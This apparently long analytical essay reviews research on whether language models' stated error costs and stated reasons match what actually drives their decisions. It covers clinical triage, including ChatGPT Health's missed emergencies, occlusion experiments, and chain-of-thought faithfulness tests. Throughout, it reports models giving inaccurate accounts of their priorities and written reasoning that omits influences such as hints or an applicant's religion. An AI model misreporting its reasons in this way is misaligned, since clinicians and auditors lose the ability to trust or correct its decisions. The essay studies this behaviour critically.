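Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, and let r be the cost ratio, with the cost of a false alarm set at 1. Keeping the patient at home costs r if they needed care, so its expected cost is p × r. Sending them in costs 1 if they didn't need care, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Referring the patient is therefore the cheaper option when

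p × r > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + r)

If a missed emergency and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for referral is a 0.5 probability of needing care. The threshold falls to 0.167 if a missed emergency is five times worse, and to 0.091 if it is ten times worse. A model that treats a missed emergency as ten times worse should therefore refer anyone with a one-in-ten chance of needing care. If a missed emergency is only a tenth as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 0.909.

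The formula can also be used to infer r from a model's decisions. A model that starts referring patients at a threshold t acts as if r = (1 − t) / t. If a model reports a ratio of 10 but refers patients only when it assigns them a probability above 0.4, its decisions imply a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5.

This discrepancy changes the decision only for patients with probabilities between 0.091 and 0.4. If 12 patients out of 100 fall in that range, the stated ratio correctly predicts the other 88 decisions, even though it is wrong by a factor of nearly seven. In a clinic where most patients fall in that range, the same ratio would predict most decisions incorrectly. The share of decisions that a stated ratio correctly predicts therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases.

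### Why choices alone are not enough

Suppose a model advises a woman with chest pain to stay at home. It may treat a missed emergency as ten times worse than a false alarm but put her chance of needing care at only 5%, below its 9.1% threshold for sending her to get care. Or it may put her chance at 30% but treat a missed emergency as only 1.5 times worse, which sets the threshold at 40%.

Watching the model decide about more patients doesn't solve the problem, because its choices depend only on the product of its cost ratio and the odds it gives each patient of needing care. The rule is to refer when that product, r × p / (1 − p), is greater than 1. Any number of pairs of odds and cost ratios give the same product. For example, if one model puts every patient's odds at twice another's figure but has half the cost ratio, the two models will always make the same choices.

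The difference matters because a model that underestimates danger needs better medical judgement, while a model with too high a threshold may only need an instruction. To separate the model's beliefs from the costs it assigns to errors, researchers ask it in a separate conversation for the probability that each patient is in danger. They can then look for the probability at which the model starts to refer patients.

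This works only if the elicited probability is the one behind the decision. If it isn't, the difference between the two distorts the estimated cost ratio. The model that claims a ratio of 10 but appears to apply 1.5 might really apply 10, if the odds it reports are consistently 6.7 times the odds its decisions depend on. The mismatch would then come from its reported probabilities. Because the stated costs and probabilities are both self-reports, a gap between stated and implied costs doesn't show which one is wrong.

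### Reported and implied costs in four diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the error costs that models report with those their diagnoses imply. Cases of structural heart disease came from hospital records, and cases of diabetes or prediabetes came from an American health survey. Cases of fever in children and colic in crying infants came from statistical networks that clinicians had specified. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort.

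One prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of the disease. A separate prompt asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model answered that it could not decide, this counted as a deferral. Other prompts asked for the relative costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, either for the disease in general (the global self-report) or for a particular patient (the case-specific self-report).

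A model that can defer has two thresholds. If a false positive costs 1, a missed illness r and a deferral d, diagnosing the illness has an expected cost of 1 − p, ruling it out has an expected cost of r × p, and deferring always costs d. Deferring is cheapest when p lies between d / r and 1 − d. With r = 5 and d = 0.4, the model should rule the illness out when p is below 0.08, diagnose it when p is above 0.6, and defer in between.

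Real decisions are not this tidy, so the researchers fitted a discrete-choice model, which extends logistic regression to three options:

P(action) = e^(−expected cost of the action) / sum of the same term for all three actions

For example, if a false positive costs 2, a missed illness costs 10 and deferring costs 1, then for a patient with a 30% chance of illness, the expected costs are 1.4 for diagnosing the illness, 3 for ruling it out and 1 for deferring. The formula gives these choices probabilities of 37%, 7.5% and 55%. The fitting procedure searches for the costs that make the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between costs matter, because multiplying all three by the same number has the same effect on the predictions as changing how random the decisions are.

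To score a set of costs, the researchers used it with the elicited probabilities to find the action with the lowest expected cost for each patient, then counted how often the language model had taken that action. The last column of the table gives the results when the decision prompt also included the model's probability estimate from the separate conversation.

| Model | Global self-report | Case-specific self-report | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in prompt |
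|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

For every model, the fitted costs matched more decisions than the self-reports did. All the models overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false positive, compared with the ratios fitted to their decisions. Including the patient's details in the prompt before the models reported their costs made the reports slightly more accurate for Llama and for GPT-5 at minimal effort, but less accurate for DeepSeek-R1. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often cannot accurately describe the costs reflected in their decisions.

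The prompt says that the model is helping to design a clinical decision support system and asks what the error costs *should* be, not which costs the model applies. A doctor could honestly say that a missed heart condition should count as ten times worse than a false alarm, yet fall short of that in practice. The study shows that the models' stated priorities predict their decisions poorly, but because of the question's wording, it is weak evidence about whether the models can describe their own behaviour.

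### How fair the comparison is

The fitted costs have an advantage over the self-reported ones because the researchers estimated and scored them on the same decisions. Freedman and Toni, by contrast, tested their attribute weights on new pairs. Ordinary overfitting is probably a small problem here, since the costs reduce to only two ratios, too few to fit individual patients. But fitting can still adjust the costs to match the model's most frequent answer, and the self-reported costs get no such adjustment.

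This matters a lot when a model defers almost every time, as Yamin and colleagues found for some combinations of model and disease. Setting the cost of deferral, d, close to zero then reproduces nearly all the decisions, almost regardless of how costly a missed illness is relative to a false positive. With d = 0.01, a cost ratio of 1 implies deferring on probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, and a ratio of 10 implies deferring from 0.001 to 0.99. Almost no patients have probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01, so the decisions contain almost no information about the ratio.

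The study's most extreme result looks like a case of this. For GPT-5 at minimal effort on diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the self-reported costs matched none. A model that always defers would produce this result if it also reported that a deferral costs at least as much as a false positive, because deferring would then never have the lowest cost. Its self-report would be badly wrong about deferral, but the 0% match would not show how the model weighs a missed illness.

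Leaving out diabetes considerably changes the average gap between how often fitted costs and global self-reports match the models' decisions. The gap remains large for GPT-5 at minimal effort, where it falls from 58 to 44 percentage points, and for DeepSeek-R1, where it falls from 32 to 23. For GPT-5 at high effort, it falls from 17 to a modest 9. For Llama it reverses, with the self-reports matching 59.0% of decisions and the fitted costs 56.6%.

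Global self-reports matched more decisions than costs fitted to those same decisions in three of the 16 combinations of model and disease: Llama on fever and crying, and GPT-5 at high effort on crying. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the whole set of decisions rather than the number of matches. A set of costs can fit well by giving a moderate probability to many decisions that it doesn't rank first. Another single set of costs could therefore match more decisions than the fitted set does.

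The decision prompt already allows a cleaner test, because it asked for the model's decision if forced, even when the model said that it could not decide. Those forced decisions can be compared with the elicited probabilities to find a single threshold, and hence a cost ratio, without involving the cost of deferral. The phrase "can you make a decision" is also an awkward measure of deferral, because it sounds like a question about confidence, whereas the cost question describes deferral as sending the patient for further testing.

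Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the elicited probabilities could explain their results. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios in the main condition by no more than 2.5%. Replacing single estimates with the average of five changed them by less than 2%. When the prompt asking for probabilities also included a cost function, the cost ratios stayed similar for most models, although Llama's changed more.

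These checks make random error an unlikely explanation. They reveal less about the consistent bias described above, in which a model always reports higher odds than it acts on, because averaging five biased answers leaves the bias intact. A related test checks whether the patient's true condition helps predict the model's decision once its reported probability is taken into account. If it does, the decision draws on information missing from the report. The simple probability question did better on this test than the version with costs for every model except Llama. This supports using the simple question but doesn't show that its answers are unbiased. Stable estimates also offer little reassurance when a model nearly always defers, because its decisions barely depend on the probabilities.

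When the decision prompt included the model's own probability, GPT-5 at high effort followed a single set of costs in 100% of cases, up from 74.6%. The models also deferred less, and the researchers infer that an explicit probability changes the preferences behind the decision. But some of the drop in deferrals may come from imitating the example of the required format at the end of each prompt, which reads "Can decide: No" in the baseline prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that contain probabilities.

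### The emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

A widely reported test of a consumer chatbot shows why it matters whether a model's beliefs or its error costs are at fault. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test run that month with 60 clinical vignettes, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, and included or omitted a potentially biasing remark and an obstacle to getting care. The service had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

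The service recommended something less urgent than emergency care in 33 of its 64 responses (51.6%) to cases that physicians had unambiguously classed as emergencies. Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary set, the service recognised all 128 emergencies involving stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta.

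The explanations that came with the errors do not rule out a problem with the model's beliefs. In one ketoacidosis case, the service named the condition, called it early or mild, and still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The model could have recognized ketoacidosis but thought the patient was unlikely to need emergency care immediately, and the triage decision depends on that second judgment. In the asthma cases, the service often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. That may have lowered the model's estimate of the probability that the patient needed emergency care, or the estimate may have been high but still below the model's threshold for advising it.

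*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, always recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. They often acknowledged severe deterioration but justified the delay by citing the absence of active suicidal intent or violence. Explanations like these include the considerations but not the probability or the threshold.

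Three of the researchers from the diagnosis study and a new colleague tried to separate the two in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). They gave the ChatGPT Health vignettes to six models, each at three levels of reasoning, and asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In separate conversations, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency room now, yes or no. They never asked what error costs the models apply or ought to apply. Comparing the probabilities with the decisions provides evidence about implied costs and steering, but only the diagnosis study tests self-described costs.

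Their main analysis used 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. It left out 384 edge cases, in which physicians thought the patient needed urgent attention but not necessarily an emergency department. A larger set of 1,248 cases included these edge cases and some textbook cases, with 640 counted as emergencies.

The models were good at ranking patients by risk. This is commonly measured by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With high reasoning, the four models in the main comparison scored 0.95–0.99 on the 576 cases and 0.88–0.94 on the larger set. The larger set is a better guide because the 64 emergencies among the 576 cases are variants of just four vignettes.

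ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies in the main set and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. The other model families caught 94–100%, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. Since all the models ranked patients well, Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the models' thresholds for flagging an emergency. Results from GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, give some support to this explanation. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a false alarm, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

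That last detail does not quite fit the explanation, because lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also produces more false alarms. An improvement without more false alarms suggests that GPT-5-mini's default decisions did not follow its own probabilities closely, and that the instruction made them more consistent as well as more cautious.

Yamin and colleagues caution that a high threshold can't explain the whole shortfall, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. They suggest that the service may not follow one consistent set of error costs. They also could not reproduce the service, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration. ChatGPT Health's published decisions agreed most closely with those of GPT-5-mini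 at medium and high reasoning, so that model is a reasonable stand-in.

The researchers describe ChatGPT Health as strongly favouring the saving of resources, but they infer this from its record against the physicians' labels, because nobody has its probabilities. When they estimated the default cost ratios of the 18 model configurations from the models' probabilities, the ratios varied widely but ranged from moderate to strong weighting of safety. GPT-5-mini was among those models, yet the paper reports that on the larger set it caught only 42% of emergencies, with 8% false alarms, which the researchers also interpret as a sign of favouring resources.

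Poor calibration could reconcile these findings. Suppose a model refers any patient whose probability of an emergency it puts above 0.2, which implies that a missed emergency is four times as bad as a false alarm. If it gives an asthma patient a probability of 0.15 and physicians consider the case an emergency, the patient stays at home. Judged by the physicians' labels, the model seems to give missed emergencies too little weight, but its mistake is to put the probability too low. The study did find that most of the models were poorly calibrated, even though they ranked patients well. So some of the missed emergencies could be due to beliefs after all. A good ranking score doesn't exclude this, because the score depends only on the order of the probabilities, which can be right even if they are all too low.

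### How the answer format changes the implied costs

A cost ratio estimated from triage decisions also depends on how the model has to answer. According to Pulse Today, a news site for British doctors, an OpenAI spokesperson said the original test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested a version of this objection on six other models.

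The researchers used the baseline version of each of the four vignettes behind the 51.6% figure. With the original prompt and its four lettered options, 17% of responses under-triaged the patient. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter, it was 21%. The judges scored all of the free-text errors as C, and these answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day. Across the full set of vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a glucose reading.

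Requiring models to answer with a letter could also have the opposite effect. A smaller experiment used a different asthma case, which language models had drafted under a physician's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 trials when it had to give a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 chose it in four trials when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

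If the format changes a model's decisions about the same patient, it will also change the cost ratio estimated from them. The same model could appear to give missed emergencies little weight in one format and a lot in another. This affects the reanalysis of ChatGPT Health, which compares a service choosing among four letters with models answering yes or no. A model that would send a patient to a doctor tomorrow can choose C in the first format, but in the second it can only answer whether the patient should go to the emergency room now.

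Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored, because each format produced a new response and other language models had to convert the free text into letters. They also tested only the baseline vignettes, on which ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of four, so their results are better compared with 25% than with 51.6%. The physician who audited their scoring did not agree with the original study that the asthma cases clearly required the emergency department. If that physician is right, most of the supposed errors are not evidence of a wrong probability or a wrong cost ratio.

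### Telling a model which costs to use

A hospital that can't rely on a model's default priorities might supply its own. Both Yamin studies tested this approach by stating a cost function in the prompt and re-estimating the costs from the model's new decisions.

In the diagnosis study, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction but often missed the target. The researchers measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so moving from a ratio of 2 to 4 counts as halfway if the instructed ratio is 8. GPT-5 at high effort was the most likely to move 80–120% of the way to the target, while at minimal effort it tended to fall short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. The ratio of missed illness to false positives moved in the wrong direction more often than the cost of deferral did.

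The fitted costs partly predicted how much an instruction would help. The researchers calculated how far losses would fall if a model adopted the requested costs exactly and kept its probabilities unchanged, and these forecasts correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs estimated after steering, which they take as evidence that the instruction works by changing the model's costs. But the higher correlation is partly circular, because those costs were estimated from the same decisions whose results they were used to predict.

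The triage study reports better results with newer models. It tested seven ratios, from treating a false alarm as 100 times worse than a missed emergency to the reverse. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the requested ratio closely across most of this range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to changes in the ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always shifted in the right direction but by too little, especially at the most extreme ratios.

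The prompt, as well as the use of newer models, may explain the improvement. The triage prompt offered no option to defer and instructed the model to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, which nearly states the threshold rule. Giving the model the threshold directly worked about as well. Success in this task shows that a model can apply a priority it is given, but not that it can report the priority it applies when it is given none.

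Yamin and colleagues also propose setting the threshold outside the model. A hospital would collect cases that its clinicians had reviewed, decide how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, and find the threshold on the model's probabilities that minimizes errors weighted by that ratio. For a badly calibrated model, the best threshold for a ratio of 5 might be well above or below 0.167. The model doesn't have to report its error costs, but its probabilities must rank patients well and keep the same relation to actual risk over time.

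*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the rule that turns probabilities into actions. The researchers tested Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each of four options: asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. On 135 decision points, its probabilities had the lowest squared error (Brier score) of five models. But when the researchers took its most probable option as its decision, it ranked fourth, and it asked for more information at only three of the 37 points that required it.

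Choosing the most probable option is right only if all mistakes are equally bad. When the researchers had Jev ask for information whenever the probability it gave to asking passed a lower threshold, it identified 17 of the 37 points using the same probabilities. They had chosen the threshold on other cases to keep unnecessary requests to 10%, but the rate on the new cases was 16%. The study was exploratory and its test set was small, so the size of this increase is uncertain, but a hospital that set a threshold this way would have to keep checking it against new patients.

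## Intervention experiments: whether the reason a model names is the one that moved its choice

A hospital that sets a threshold for a model cares how the model treats errors in general, but a doctor is more likely to ask why it made a particular recommendation. If the model says it chose one drug over another because it was safer, the doctor can test the claim by occlusion, which means describing the two drugs as equally safe and asking again. Freedman and Toni used this test in their study of choices between drugs, policies and software.

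### Naming a reason after choosing

The policies varied in effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation, and the software varied in capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability. Freedman and Toni left the goals and attributes open to interpretation so that no answer was obviously correct. They prompted the model to choose an option and then give "the single most important attribute for that choice", without any explanation, so a complete answer might be "A. Safety."

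They tested four models, each with and without thinking, a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers. They also tried a second way of asking, in which they showed the model the same two profiles in a new conversation and asked it to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each difference was. They counted the highest-scoring attribute on which the profiles differed as the model's answer.

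The fitted regression was 80.4% accurate on new pairs, compared with 69.2% for equal weights. The attribute the models named matched the one that drove the choice in 61.0% of cases, and the highest-scoring attribute matched it about as often.

The scoring method is probably a little better than this suggests. Suppose efficacy contributes 1.0 and durability 0.9 in favour of drug A, while safety contributes 1.2 in favour of drug B. The regression predicts A, and the driver is efficacy because it contributes most in A's favour. A model that gives safety the highest score correctly identifies the largest contribution, but the comparison counts its answer as a mismatch because safety favours B.

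Thinking had an uneven effect. The table averages the results over drugs, policies and software.

| Model | Choices predicted, no thinking | Choices predicted, thinking | Named attribute matched driver, no thinking | Named attribute matched driver, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
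| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

With thinking on, agreement between the reason a model named and the one that moved its choice rose by 9 to 16 percentage points for three models and fell by 13 for Ministral. But Ministral's thinking mode is a separately trained version of the model, so its two modes differ in more than the amount of reasoning. Its choices also became much harder to predict, which lowers agreement even if the model explains itself equally well.

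Thinking can also change the decision itself. When four small models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explained their reasoning before choosing, their bias towards an option's position grew in three of them, and in the fourth it reversed direction and became stronger. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with matched non-reasoning ones on biases such as anchoring and framing, and found no model family in which the reasoning model was less biased. So if a model's stated priorities match its choices better with thinking switched on, that doesn't mean they better describe the choice it would have made without thinking.

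### What guessing would achieve

The 25% expected from blind guessing is too low a baseline for a model that has just made a choice, because only the attributes that favour the chosen option are plausible answers.

Every pair in the experiment involves a trade-off, meaning that each option is better on at least one of the four attributes. If the experimenters drew the levels evenly, each attribute is equally likely to favour A, favour B or be tied. The four attributes then have 81 equally likely patterns, and 50 of them involve a trade-off. If the model picks a side at random, one attribute favours its choice in 28 of the 50 patterns, two do in 18 and three do in 4. Guessing among the favourable attributes would identify the one that drove the choice in 28 + 18/2 + 4/3 = 38.3 cases out of 50, or 77%. If the model always picks the option that is better on more attributes, more attributes tend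 to favour its choice, and the rate falls to 59%.

Both rates are too high to compare directly with the 61.0%, which is based on the driver of the choice the regression *predicted*. That prediction was wrong in 19.6% of cases. In those cases, the driver favours the option the model rejected, so no sensible reason for the actual choice can match it. Multiplying both rates by 0.804 to account for this gives a range of 48–62% for the guesser. Counting each option's advantages predicted only 63.4% of the models' choices, so the models often picked the option with fewer advantages, and the guesser's true rate is probably in the mid-50s.

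Freedman and Toni report no baseline of this kind. If the estimate is about right, the attribute a model names is, on average, only slightly more informative about the driver than the choice itself. Results varied widely, though. GPT-5-mini with thinking matched the driver in 85.2% of policy cases, well above what guessing could achieve. GPT-5-nano without thinking matched it in only 36.8% of software cases. This is so far below the guesser's score that the model probably kept naming some other attribute rather than answering at random.

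A separate experiment on cybersecurity plans for a hospital, with six attributes, avoids the problem of wrong predictions because it compared the model's stated reason with the attribute that drove its actual choice. Without thinking, GPT-5-mini named the driver in 64.4% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 56.0%. If the experimenters built the pairs in the same way, guessing would be right 41–59% of the time by the same calculation. GPT-5-mini clearly did better than that, but Qwen3-14B may not have.

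Disagreement fell from 42.0% in the quarter of cases with the smallest margins to 11.0% in the quarter with the largest, partly because there were fewer near-ties and partly because there were fewer plausible answers. When only one attribute favours the chosen option, the second-largest contribution is zero or negative, so the margin tends to be wide. The widest-margin quarter must therefore include many cases with only one plausible answer, which makes its low disagreement weak evidence of self-knowledge. The 11.0% disagreement that remains is also more serious than it first appears, because some of those answers probably named an attribute that was tied or that favoured the rejected option.

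### Taking the reason away

Occlusion tests the named reason more directly, by changing the options. Freedman and Toni deleted an attribute from both profiles or set it to medium in both, then had the model choose again. They did this for each attribute with GPT-5-mini choosing drugs, Qwen3-14B choosing policies and Ministral-3-14B choosing software, all with thinking turned off. Removing the attribute with the most weight in the regression changed the most choices.

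In 314 cases from these three settings, the model named one attribute as its reason and the regression identified another as the driver of the choice. Deleting the driver changed the choice in 186 of them (59.2%), while deleting the named attribute changed it in 113 (36.0%). Setting the attribute to medium for both options changed the choice in 59.6% of cases for the driver and 30.6% for the named attribute. When the model and the regression disagreed, the regression therefore better predicted which attribute would change the choice.

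Unlike the 61.0%, this is causal evidence, because the experimenters altered the options and observed the effect. But it only shows the effect of the text in the prompt, not how the model computed its answer. It also doesn't show that the named attribute was irrelevant. Suppose efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.0 towards drug A, and durability contributes 1.5 towards drug B, so A leads by 0.7. Equalising efficacy puts B ahead by 0.5, and equalising safety puts B ahead by 0.3, so either change reverses the choice. A model that named safety would have named the smaller of the two contributions towards A, but safety would still have been decisive.

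The test can also miss a real influence. If durability contributes only 0.5 towards B, A stays ahead when the experimenters equalise either efficacy or safety alone, even though both helped produce the choice. Deleting the driver left the choice unchanged in 128 of the 314 cases, and the test may have missed a real influence in some of them.

Some choices would have changed even if nothing had been removed. Across all eight settings, two answers to reordered or repeated versions of the same problem differed about 27% of the time. If the 314 cases were similarly unstable, that instability could account for most of the changes seen after the named attribute was removed. Repeating the original prompts unchanged would show how many it accounts for, but Freedman and Toni do not report such a comparison for these cases. This instability should affect both rates, so it can't easily explain the gap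 of 23 to 29 points between them.

The stated reason changed more often than the choice did. When Freedman and Toni equalised reliability, for example, Ministral's choice changed in 38.0% of cases and its stated reason in 56.2%. They interpret a similar pattern in the hospital experiment as a sign that reasons are less stable than choices, but a model that reported its reasons perfectly would show this pattern too. If it chose a program for its reliability and the programs are now equally reliable, it may still choose the same one, but for a different reason.

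*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied a version of this test to clinical trial eligibility. Language models decided whether patients were eligible and named the conditions that ruled a patient out. The researchers then edited the patient's record so that those conditions no longer applied. The best model changed its decision to eligible in 65.0% of cases, and a matching system called LLMMatch did so in 48.9%.

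A patient may be ineligible for a second reason that the model didn't mention, which would make its explanation true but incomplete. The study also compared these models with the researchers' own system, which passes by design because it derives the decision from the stated conditions. Still, a clinician who corrected everything on the model's list would often get the same refusal.

### Whether the fitted driver is the right standard

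So far the regression has been the standard for a correct answer, but it could be wrong. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives. One lets a two-step lead count for more or less than twice a one-step lead. The other estimates a separate probability for each combination of differences, which allows attributes to interact, and uses the first alternative where there is little data.

The three regression models gave similar results. They predicted 80.4%, 80.5% and 80.6% of choices, and the named attribute matched the driver each one identified in 61.0%, 60.9% and 60.5% of cases. For the three main kinds of option, the original regression identified the same driver as the first alternative in 95.8% of cases and as the second in 92.9%. The regressions therefore disagree about the driver far too rarely to explain most of the mismatch between named attributes and drivers.

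However, all three models assume that only the difference between the options matters, so they treat low against medium the same as medium against high. A language model that refuses any drug with low safety would treat those two comparisons very differently. It could correctly report "safety" and still disagree with all three answer keys. Setting safety to medium for both drugs would remove any low rating as well as the difference, so that version of the occlusion test could help reveal such a rule if researchers compared pairs at different levels.

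Freedman and Toni also took the most common answer across the twelve versions and repeats of each problem. The most common choice matched the regression's prediction 87.0% of the time, up from 80.4% for single answers, but the most common named attribute matched the driver only 57.2% of the time (49–64%). If random slips caused most of the mismatches between the named attribute and the driver, taking the most common answer should have removed many of them. It evidently did not, although the uncertainty range is wide. This suggests that the models tend to repeat the same mismatch, either because their reports are consistently wrong or because the regression is.

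### Superficial belief or a different question

Freedman and Toni describe their results as evidence of "superficial belief". The term comes from superficialism, the philosophical view that having a belief consists in stable patterns of outward behaviour, regardless of the internal mechanism. The models behave as if guided by priorities, since their choices are predictable and respond to the right interventions. Freedman and Toni call these priorities local and probabilistic, because they apply to a narrow kind of decision and vary somewhat from one answer to the next, and say that models have only a limited ability to report them in words.

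The evidence supports the first part of this, which is a modest claim. The phrase "verbal access" goes further, because it implies that the priorities exist somewhere for the model to look up. Superficialism, which treats what a model says as part of its behaviour, just like what it chooses, gives no special reason to think so. If a model regularly chooses based on efficacy but cites safety, the pattern is mixed, and its choices are not obviously a better guide to what it believes than its words.

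Another, more ordinary explanation is that the model's answer describes something different from what the regression measures. A doctor might choose between two drugs of nearly equal efficacy because one has fewer side effects. Asked for the most important attribute, she might still say efficacy, since a drug that doesn't work is useless however safe it is. Her answer would be true of prescribing in general, even though side effects decided this choice.

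Some of the scores seem to mix an attribute's general importance with its importance in the case at hand. If two drugs are equal on an attribute, it can't decide between them, so its score should be zero. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen without thinking, and Ministral with thinking, gave tied attributes a positive score 87–89% of the time. The average score was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes that differed.

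GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen with thinking almost always gave tied attributes a score of zero. These are also the three settings in which thinking improved agreement between the named attribute and the driver. So thinking may have helped partly by making the models treat the question as being about this particular pair. The evidence is indirect, because the scores and the named attributes came from separate conversations.

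Models can also give different kinds of reasons depending on whether they explain themselves before or after deciding. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. When the models reasoned before deciding, they mostly appealed to duties and principles, such as equality or protecting the vulnerable. When they decided first and explained afterwards, they appealed more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. Reasoning first may have changed how the models decided, so both kinds of explanation could be accurate. But an auditor who asks for explanations only after the decision, using a prompt like Freedman and Toni's, could get a one-sided picture of the reasons a model gives.

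Asking the model a different question would help to separate the two readings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical language models, distinguishes between citing facts that support an answer and identifying a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate. Freedman and Toni's prompt is closer to asking for supporting facts. Researchers could instead ask the model which attribute would be most likely to change its choice if both options were equal on it, and then equalise that attribute. If the model's answers to this question matched the occlusion results much better, the original mismatch would be largely due to the prompt's wording.

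### Reasoning written before the answer

Early tests found that a model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, can omit what changed its answer. This was discouraging because written reasoning looks like a better source than a single word given after the fact, since the model produces it before the answer and can use it. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the multiple-choice options could change a model's answer without any corresponding change in its stated reasoning. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that those models disclosed relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

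These tests show that written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, when nobody has planted a hint. They are also becoming less useful, because newer models follow such hints less often, and a model that ignores a hint has no influence to disclose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem.

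Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out of their explanations, without using hints. They had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, and edited each application to add or remove one feature, such as a female name or a formal tone. They reported a feature if it reliably shifted decisions but the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one and as acceptable in the other.

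Claude probably left out less than the 12.4% suggests. Arcuschin and colleagues sampled one answer per version, so some decisions would have changed by chance rather than because of religion. Suppose 8% of decisions changed in favour of the minority applicant and 4% changed the other way, a net shift of 4 points. If chance changes are equally common in both directions, religion caused only a third of all the changes, and a perfectly candid model would cite it in a third of them rather than in all of them. Claude's 12.4% is still well below a third.

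Most of the reported effects were also small, at 2 to 6 points. A model could correctly name income as its main reason for approving a loan and omit a slight preference that changes its decision in a few close cases. For a hospital or a bank, the omitted preference may matter more than the main reason, particularly if it concerns race or religion. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such features far more often than the other models, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant. The study counted even a dismissal as disclosure, so Grok's short list of undisclosed influences doesn't mean these features had no effect on it.

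### Whether the written steps do any work

An explanation can mention everything relevant and still make no difference to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and as necessary if altering it changes the answer. Experiments that add hints or edit applications test for completeness.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how much each step of a model's reasoning contributes to its final answer. They stopped the model after each step, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked its own work in two similar-looking sentences. The first didn't change the chance of reaching that answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

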